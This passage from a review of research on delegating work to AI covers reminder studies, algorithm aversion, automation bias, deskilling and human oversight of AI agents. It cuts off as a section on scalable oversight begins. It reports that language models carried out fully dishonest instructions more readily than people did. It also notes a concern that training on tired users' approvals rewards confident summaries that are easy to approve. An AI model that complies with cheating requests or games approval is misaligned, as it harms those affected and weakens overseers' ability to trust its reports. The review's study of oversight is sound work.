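Both groups used reminders too often. When reminders were worth 5.1 points per circle, using them earned the first group about 4.9 points per circle on average, while relying on memory would have earned them 6.5. Doubt about their memories could explain most of this. Someone who remembered only 47% of the circles would be right to switch to reminders at about 4.9 points, close to where this group did. But by the end of the task they estimated their accuracy at 59%, which would justify switching only at about 6 points, so doubt may not be the whole explanation.

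Feedback halved the excess, from 1.6 points to 0.8. A second experiment with 416 people had a similar result and also showed that making predictions without feedback didn't help.

### Doubt and effort

People may set a reminder to extend their reach, because they expect to forget, or to save attention, because they could remember but would rather not bother. The behavior looks the same in both cases, so researchers have had to vary people's confidence in their memory and the effort of remembering separately.

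In 2020, Gilbert and colleagues changed people's confidence by giving some participants easier practice rounds and by describing the same level of performance to some as excellent and to others as leaving room for improvement. People who had easy practice or heard praise became more confident and used fewer reminders, although they remembered no more than the others. In *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, Boldt and Gilbert found that less confident people set more reminders even when nobody had told them they could.

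To test whether people overuse reminders partly to avoid effort, Sachdeva and Gilbert paid some participants according to their points. Paid participants overused reminders less than unpaid ones, though they still overused them. Payment would not have changed which choice seemed best to people who only doubted their memories, so some of the excess came from a wish to avoid the effort of remembering. Similarly, participants in the 2020 experiment who had both easy practice and praise became overconfident, yet they still used more reminders than was best for their scores.

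This may explain why an earlier attempt at training failed. Engeler and Gilbert, in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, gave people nine practice rounds with feedback. Their estimates of their own memories improved, but they still overused reminders. They earned no money for choosing well, so they had little reason to try. Ngai and Gilbert added the bonus for this reason, but they also used a more sensitive measure, and either change could explain their better result.

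People can also set too few reminders. Scarampi and Gilbert compared adults aged 65 to 84 with adults aged 18 to 30. The older group remembered less but overestimated how well they would do. They set only slightly more reminders than the younger group, not enough to make up for their poorer memory. So the people who most need reminders may not realise it.

Other influences on delegation have little to do with saving attention or extending reach. In another experiment by Scarampi and Gilbert, people who first had to use reminders tended to keep using them when later given a choice, and people who first relied on memory tended to keep doing that. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* reports that presenting points as gains or losses also affected how often people used reminders, independently of confidence. If people decide whether to use AI agents in the same way, an employer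 who requires staff to use one for a month may affect how much they use it long afterwards.

### Whether saving a file frees the mind

The case for saving attention assumes that people can use the freed attention for something else. Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, tested this with 20 psychology students. In each round, students studied a file with ten nouns for 20 seconds, then either saved it or closed it without saving. They knew they could study a saved list again before being tested on it. They then studied a second list and tried to recall it. Students recalled 43% of the second list when they had saved the first and 33% when they had not.

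The gain depended on the computer being reliable. In a second experiment, with 48 students and lists of eight words, half the students got an error message whenever they tried to reopen a saved file. These students recalled 35% of the second list whether or not they had saved the first. Students whose files opened normally recalled 39% of the second list when they had saved the first and 30% when they had not.

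The third experiment varied the length of the first list. When it had eight words, saving it raised recall of the second list from 30% to 44%. When it had only two, recall of the second list was 48% or 49% whether or not students saved the first list, because there was almost nothing to offload. Saving the long list therefore prevented most of the drop in recall caused by keeping it in mind.

The experiments were small, with only 40 students in the third, but later work supports the effect. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset of items are saved*, found it even when people saved only some of the material.

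The result with the faulty files is the most relevant to oversight. Students gained nothing from saving a list if they couldn't count on getting it back. Likewise, a principal who has to keep an eye on an unreliable agent may still worry about the work she has handed over. A reliable aid has a drawback too. In an experiment that Stone and Storm cite, people remembered fewer facts when they believed a computer had saved them.

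### Turning away from algorithms

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied whether people would let an algorithm make a judgement for them, rather than just store a decision they had already made, as a reminder does. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about a real past student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. They could earn $1 for each of ten predictions that came within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank. Beforehand, they had to choose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would count.

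The model's predictions missed by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own, and choosing the model would have raised the average bonus from $1.38 to $1.78. Participants who had first seen the model's predictions next to the true results in 15 practice cases were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, although the model made about half as much error as they did. Even people who had watched the model beat them in practice were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform, and the difference was clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it every time, but seeing their own larger mistakes did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

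Unrealistic expectations may have been part of the problem. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about 2.

Participants made all ten predictions whichever option they chose, so choosing the model saved them no work. That makes the study a fairly clean test of the second reason for delegating. Confidence in their own ability mattered here as well. In a further study, some participants earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5 percentiles. Compared with other participants, they were more confident in their own predictions and about equally confident in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model.

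### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some people heard that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was other people's average guess.

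Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice they were given. When estimating a weight, people who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way on average, equivalent to changing a guess from 183 pounds to 174 when the advice was 163. Those who thought it came from people moved 30% of the way. The gap was similar when participants predicted how songs would place in the charts (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to favour human advice.

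The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had seen no predictions chose the model more often than they chose a human. People seem willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it fail.

In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Expertise gives people a better chance of catching mistakes in work they delegate, but it can also make them too slow to accept help.

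People develop this aversion only when they see the mistakes. In the 2015 studies, the researchers showed participants the right answers. Nobody will show the plumber the right answers for her foreign flat, so she may keep trusting an agent that has already made mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. They saw this as hopeful because their model forecast better than people did, but it is less hopeful when no one has established that the algorithm is better.

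Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A small adjustment may be useful if the person knows something the algorithm doesn't, but it gives someone who can't judge the forecast little more than a feeling of control.

### Harder tasks

If people delegate to extend their reach, they should delegate more as tasks get harder. In Gilbert's early experiments, people were much more likely to set reminders when they had to remember three instructions instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. They also remembered worst without help in these conditions. Huang and colleagues cite experiments and workplace studies in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even when the AI was less accurate on them.

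Difficulty alone cannot show which of the two reasons leads people to delegate, because a harder task takes more effort and also makes people less sure of themselves. In Logg's weight experiment, people who found the guess harder did not rely more on the advice. That is weak evidence against an effect of difficulty, because everyone judged the same photograph, so the differences in difficulty were between people rather than tasks.

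The finding that Huang and colleagues cite is worrying. A person who finds a task hard is often right to want help, but she can't tell from her own difficulty whether the machine can do it well.

### Choosing whether to check an AI system

Reminder experiments offer people two options, but a person using an AI system has a third, which is to delegate and then check. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, offered this option to 56 people at a technical university in Milan, most of them computer science students. Participants each watched seven short videos of everyday actions and answered a question about the order of events, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI system. Some of these answers did come from Google's Gemini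 2.5 Flash, and the others were simply the correct answers.

After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said how they would handle a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and check its work in 59% of the 392 cases, to do the task without it in 29%, and to delegate fully in 12%. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But even at the highest trust rating, participants still chose to check the AI's work in 37 of 64 cases.

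This probably overstates how much people check. Participants only had to say they would check, which took no effort, and no mistake could hurt them. They had also just answered the question themselves, so they could judge the AI's answer more easily.

Participants became more willing to delegate during the session. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each further video, so they roughly tripled from the first video to the seventh. Trust showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues can't say whether people were getting used to the system, learning the task or getting tired. If they were tired, they were delegating to save attention. Whatever the cause, asking about trust once at the start of a job would not have revealed the change.

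### Delegating to avoid the blame

Some people gain from delegating a task even when it takes no effort or skill. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies in *Nature*, with more than 8,000 participants, on whether delegating to machines makes people less honest. In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. Reading a die is easy, so people have little reason to delegate it to save attention or extend their reach.

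When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they delegated by writing explicit rules for a machine, such as which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. In another version, they set only a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, so they could profit from a lie without spelling it out. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

The vaguer instruction would be just as convenient for the plumber. She might never tell her agent to invent expenses, but she could tell it to get her the largest possible refund and then not ask how it did so.

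Participants cheated more through machines whether they had chosen to delegate or the researchers had required it, so the effect doesn't come only from dishonest people seeking out machines. The studies therefore show more clearly how people behave once they delegate than why they delegate. Moral distance is a benefit of delegation, and some people probably delegate to get it, but that is an inference.

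Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either human agents or large language models. People did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Here the person delegating the task needs oversight, whereas the usual worry is about the agent.

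### From short tasks to long delegations

Almost all of these choices took seconds and had only a few dollars or pounds at stake. Some evidence suggests they resemble everyday choices. Ngai and Gilbert cite a study in which confidence also predicted whether people set reminders for their own daily plans. But remembering an errand is very different from letting an agent run a set of accounts for a month.

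The participants could also do every task to some extent. They could remember some circles, guess a weight and rank a student. None of the experiments included a task wholly beyond them, such as applying a tax treaty they had never read. The evidence on extending reach therefore comes only from people who wanted a better result than they could get alone.

These experiments need tasks with known answers, which removes much of the difficulty of real delegation. Ngai and Gilbert measured each person's accuracy with and without reminders, so they could tell that people overused them. No one can make that comparison for the plumber's tax return. She would need to know how often she and the agent each make mistakes on returns like hers, and she files only one a year.

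The tasks also left out most of the work of delegating, such as explaining what you want, answering an agent's questions and deciding when to step in. In most of the experiments, people chose an aid and had to keep it for one or ten rounds, whereas someone whose agent works for hours can change her mind along the way. Chiatti and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a study that would record what people hand over, what they inspect and when they take control back.

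## Experiments on people who supervise work they could do themselves

When people delegate a task to a machine, someone usually has to watch the machine. If they delegated to save attention, watching it uses up some of the attention they saved. Since the 1940s, starting with studies of radar operators, psychologists have tested how well people do this kind of supervision. They have found that people often miss a machine's mistakes even when they can do the task themselves and know what a mistake looks like.

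### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable. But the operators still have to do whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, watch the automatic controls, and take over when those fail.

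Taking over is difficult. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices make it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so experts who have only watched for a long time may perform like novices when they take over. They also take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Finally, they need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but there isn't time to do that in an emergency.

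A company installs automatic controls because they do the job better than the operators, then asks the operators to check them. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The problem is worst for supervisors who are less capable than the machine, but even an expert can't redo a fast computer's decisions as it makes them.

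Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to watch automated plants had learned by running them, but their successors would not have. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

The paper reports little data of its own. Its account of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present is an anecdote. But other researchers have tested most of its claims separately.

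### Watching for rare events

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a test in which a pointer ticked around a blank dial and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. People had to watch the dial for two hours and report the double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

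Bainbridge concluded from studies like this that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. That conclusion is stronger than Mackworth's results support. Losing a tenth of the submarines is serious, but his volunteers were still catching most of the jumps at the end.

How rare mistakes are may matter more than how long people watch for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. When half of the pictures contained one, people missed 7% of the tools. When 1% did, they missed 30%. They could recognise a tool equally well in both cases, but they gave up the search sooner when they rarely found anything. If the same holds for people who check machines' work, they will miss a larger share of the mistakes as the machines improve. The total number they miss may still fall. In 1,000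 pictures, people would miss 35 tools when half of the pictures contained one and three when 1% did.

### Machines that are steadily reliable

People who delegate to save attention usually have plenty of other work to do, unlike Mackworth's volunteers. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three jobs. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks, while a computer watched four gauges and corrected faults. The researchers warned them that the computer would miss some faults, which they had to catch themselves.

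Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants the computer always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught nine. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. By the end of the fourth block, participants whose computer alternated were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Participants whose computer was consistent caught far fewer, with no clear difference between the 14-fault and nine-fault groups.

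One could defend some of this neglect, because in Huang and colleagues' model a sensible worker stops checking an AI system that is reliable enough. But people also neglected a computer that missed seven faults out of 16, which plainly needed watching. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. People who'd had a steady computer then improved, but they didn't catch up with the others.

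Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, how well people caught failures differed substantially between steady and changeable automation. When watching the gauges was the only task, this difference disappeared and people caught failures very efficiently with either kind.

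People can supervise a machine well, at least for half an hour, if they do nothing else, but then delegating has saved them no attention. Faults were far more frequent in these experiments than in most real systems. Even the better computer left a person two faults to catch every ten minutes.

### Accepting a wrong answer

People can miss a machine's mistakes because they don't check its output. Even when they do check, they can be misled by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

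In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put students in a simulated cockpit with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that prompted them to respond to events. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

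Professional experience helps people catch a tool's mistakes, but not reliably. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. The remaining errors included any mistakes the radiologists made on their own, as well as those they made by following the suggestion.

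Both experiments suggest that supervisors should look at the evidence before they see the machine's answer. A radiologist who has already written down her own rating can compare it with the machine's. But she has also done the whole job herself, so she gains a second opinion and saves no time.

### Taking the work back

Supervisors may also have to take over when a machine fails. Eighteen experiments, most of them with students, have compared lower and higher degrees of automation. In each comparison, the more automated system either did more of the same kind of work or went further along the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

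A pooled analysis measured how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by each outcome, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical):

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |
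| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but make people worse at recovering from a breakdown. The reduction in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The analysis recorded only whether each experiment found a significant difference, so it measured how consistent the effects were, not how large.

Both main effects were stronger in the six experiments that compared systems that only analyse a situation with systems that choose what to do about it. In those experiments, the correlation was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery, although the second figure appears to come from only two experiments. Choosing the action themselves seems to keep people ready to take over.

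If so, Karnofsky's tool that only advises is less of a safeguard than it looks. A program that recommends the best route has already chosen for the driver, even if she is free to ignore it. She might stay readier with a map that shows the traffic and lets her choose the route.

### Skill that people lose and skill they never gain

The people in these experiments had stopped paying attention, but they usually still knew how to do the task. A break or a warning might have restored their attention. Skill loss is slower and harder to study, because researchers have to follow people who already have the skill while a machine does their work.

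The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The system was then on some days and off on others, so they could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did them all, and each had already done more than 2,000.

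Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed and that adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of those differences. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent searching, which strongly affects how much they find.

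Another possible explanation is that the doctors hurried because they were busier. The paper reports that the centres did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI.

Even if the AI system did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over an average of 28 years. They may still have been able to recognise adenomas but searched for them less thoroughly. Zhou mentions an experiment in which viewers' eyes moved less over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking them. By Heydari's distinction, such doctors would need a reason to search rather than retraining. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues,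 as reassuring.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even though they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or working out that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade. These results suggest that thinking skills fade first, and those are the skills a supervisor most needs. But there were no earlier tests of the same pilots, so we don't know how good they used to be.

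In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a randomised trial that tested whether using an AI assistant keeps people from gaining a skill. The 52 programmers, mostly junior, knew the language Python but not the library (a collection of ready-made code) that they had to use for two short tasks. Half had the assistant, which could write the code for them. All of them then took a quiz without help. Those who had worked by hand averaged 67%, compared with 50% for those who had the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

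The programmers didn't know the library beforehand, so the trial can't show whether experts' skills decline. But because the assistant was assigned at random, the trial is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. The results also suggest that much depends on how people delegate. Programmers who had the assistant write everything averaged below 40% on the quiz, while some who asked it to explain things scored about as well as those who had worked by hand. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, though, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able to begin with. They took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether a few weeks of ordinary work would have closed the gap.

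The difference matters to an employer. A company whose experts are losing a skill can give them regular practice. If its new staff never acquire the skill, the company may not notice until the experts retire, much as Bainbridge feared.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more harshly: "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, reasoning and messages faster than anyone can read them. Users have to judge each step while pursuing their own goals, and they tire of requests for approval, so they take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also get less practice at the work, so they become worse at spotting what the shortcuts miss.

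Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that Bainbridge didn't have to consider. If developers train AI systems on the approval of tired users, the training rewards confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

The slogan also goes beyond the evidence. Most of the studies behind it concern people who used automation and stopped doing the work. Someone who reviews code all day gets less practice writing it but a lot of practice reading it, and Heydari models these as separate skills. Careful oversight might even preserve the ability to oversee. The experiments give more reason to worry about careless oversight, which people drift into when a machine seems steady and they have other things to do.

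Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that they must authorise while it is still running. This distinction is fair for an agent that works fast, but weaker for one that finishes a draft and waits.

They propose many remedies and recommend using several together. Some deliberately slow people down, such as by making them record their own view before they see the agent's. Others include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that show whether a supervisor is still paying attention. They also want employers to stop rewarding reviewers for speed and to avoid assigning checks to anyone who benefits from approval. They report no test of all the remedies together,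 but researchers have tested several of them.

Delaying a tool's advice helps people avoid following its mistakes, to some extent. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make decisions about the nutrition in meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or click to see it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to show the advice immediately.

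Older experiments also support breaks and practice. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their accuracy. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy returned an automated monitoring task to people for ten minutes partway through a session, and those people then caught more of the automation's failures. In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues also switched tasks between person and computer every ten minutes and found no lasting loss when people took the tasks back. All of these experiments lasted hours at most, so they show that practice restores attention, but not how much practice would preserve a surgeon's or a programmer's skill over years.

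Planted errors are more contentious. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards that it was a test. The screener learns that she missed something without concluding that the machine is broken. The same could work for an agent's drafts, provided someone tracks the planted errors and removes them.

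### Spot checks and alarms

If mistakes are easy to see and undo, a supervisor may not need to watch constantly, and could instead check a sample of the finished work and rely on an alarm for the rest. Bainbridge partly agreed. She thought that alarms had to detect rare faults, and that a process should shut down automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded students' answers, a job the experts could do themselves. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The experts felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI was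 bad at. The researchers recorded what the experts thought of each approach, not how many wrong grades it caught.

How well a random sample works depends on how common the mistakes are. Suppose the plumber's agent has sorted 200 receipts and put ten in the wrong category. If she checks 20 at random, she has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and then she would know to look further. If only one receipt is wrong, her chance of finding it is 10%. That chance is acceptable when the mistake is a misfiled receipt, but too low when the mistake is a payment of her savings to a stranger.

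Alarms can check every action, so they suit rare mistakes better. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are harmful. An alarm that catches nine of the ten, and goes off wrongly for 1% of the harmless actions, sounds about 109 times. A person can investigate 109 cases far more easily than 10,000. But only one alarm in 12 is real, which tempts her to dismiss them, and the alarm still misses one harmful action.

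Silent failures are difficult to catch. People come to rely on alarms as they do on other machines, and students in Skitka's experiment missed two fifths of the events their aid failed to flag. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. As partial answers, she suggested alarms on the alarms and systems that fail obviously. But she pointed out that automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

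Light oversight is therefore better suited to the receipts than to a colonoscopy, where nothing signals a missed adenoma and the patient may learn of it only years later.

### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or grade students. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

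These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments known as the digital omnibus have moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses like those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The plumber's tax agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but making people aware of the bias may not help much. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some people about it before a simulated flight. The training made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events that the computer did not flag. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Separate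 checks may work better than a crew that shares a screen, but the experiment is a reason to test this before relying on it.

The larger gap is that Article 14 requires suppliers to make oversight possible but doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch mistakes. A system could have clear displays, a stop button and a trained overseer who still approves nearly everything, as people in these experiments tended to do.

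Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He thinks the policies also do harm, because a person with the final say makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and draws the blame when it fails. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its oversight plan works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

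The experiments support Green's demand for evidence more than his pessimism about people. Skitka's students responded to 97% of events when they had no aid, and Parasuraman's participants caught failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task. How well a person oversees a tool depends heavily on how the job is arranged, and an agency can measure that. A university that uses AI to grade exams could slip some wrongly graded papers into the pile and count how many its lecturers catch. It could repeat the count each year and also have the lecturers mark a few papers unaided, to find out whether those who missed errors had stopped looking or had forgotten how to mark.

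## Experiments on supervising machines that outperform their supervisors

A lecturer who doubts an AI system's grade can mark the exam herself, but this is a poor check if the system marks better than she does, because it will usually be right when they disagree. In the off-switch game, a machine gains by deferring to a person only if the person makes few enough mistakes, and many supervisors would make too many. Researchers have measured what people still contribute when they supervise a machine that outperforms them, and whether other AI systems can help them contribute more.

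### When the machine is the stronger partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the paper converted every comparison to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

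Across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Much depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team in the pool gave people three tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI. On two of them, the share of correct answers was:

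| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the machine. The table fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The hotel reviews show why a supervisor might not notice the problem. The AI raises her accuracy from 55% to 69%, so she has good reason to think the arrangement works, and she doesn't learn that the AI alone would have scored 73%.

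These averages cover very different experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the same analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI system can do only with the other's help, which might be where cooperation helps most.

Few of those AI systems were generative. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, analyzed 420 papers on generative AI. They again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

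The researchers delegated this second analysis to AI agents, which found the papers, read them and extracted the figures. At each stage, the researchers checked 30 papers themselves and had a model from a different company recheck random samples. When that model checked the data extracted from 30 papers, it found no wrong figures, but the researchers accept that models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

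In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly, while the majority answer of a few people was correct 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even picking the correct answer whenever either side had it would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. Choosing between the answers based on each side's confidence gave 69.3%, almost no improvement, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

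### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI estimated the risk of cancer from each scan and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the rest. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

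Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. False alarms were equally rare in both groups. AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% in interim results from 2023, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). That is about 1.12 readings per scan instead of two, so roughly one scan in eight had a second reader.

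The delegation saved the attention of radiologists who could have read the scans themselves. It also extended their reach, because screening found cancers that two unaided readers would probably have missed.

The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, and that about 82 and 93 women, respectively, had interval cancers. Screening with AI support therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer women had interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared later still, and some might never have caused harm. More encouragingly, fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89).

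The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added. The radiologists were also experts, unlike the people judging hotel reviews. Using the AI to choose which scans a second expert should read, while leaving decisions about patients to radiologists, seems to have helped. But if the AI gives a dangerous scan a low score, only one person can catch the mistake.

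### Three methods for a weaker supervisor

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. To test these methods, researchers deliberately put the supervisor at a disadvantage, either by hiding information from a human judge or by using a small AI model to supervise a larger one.

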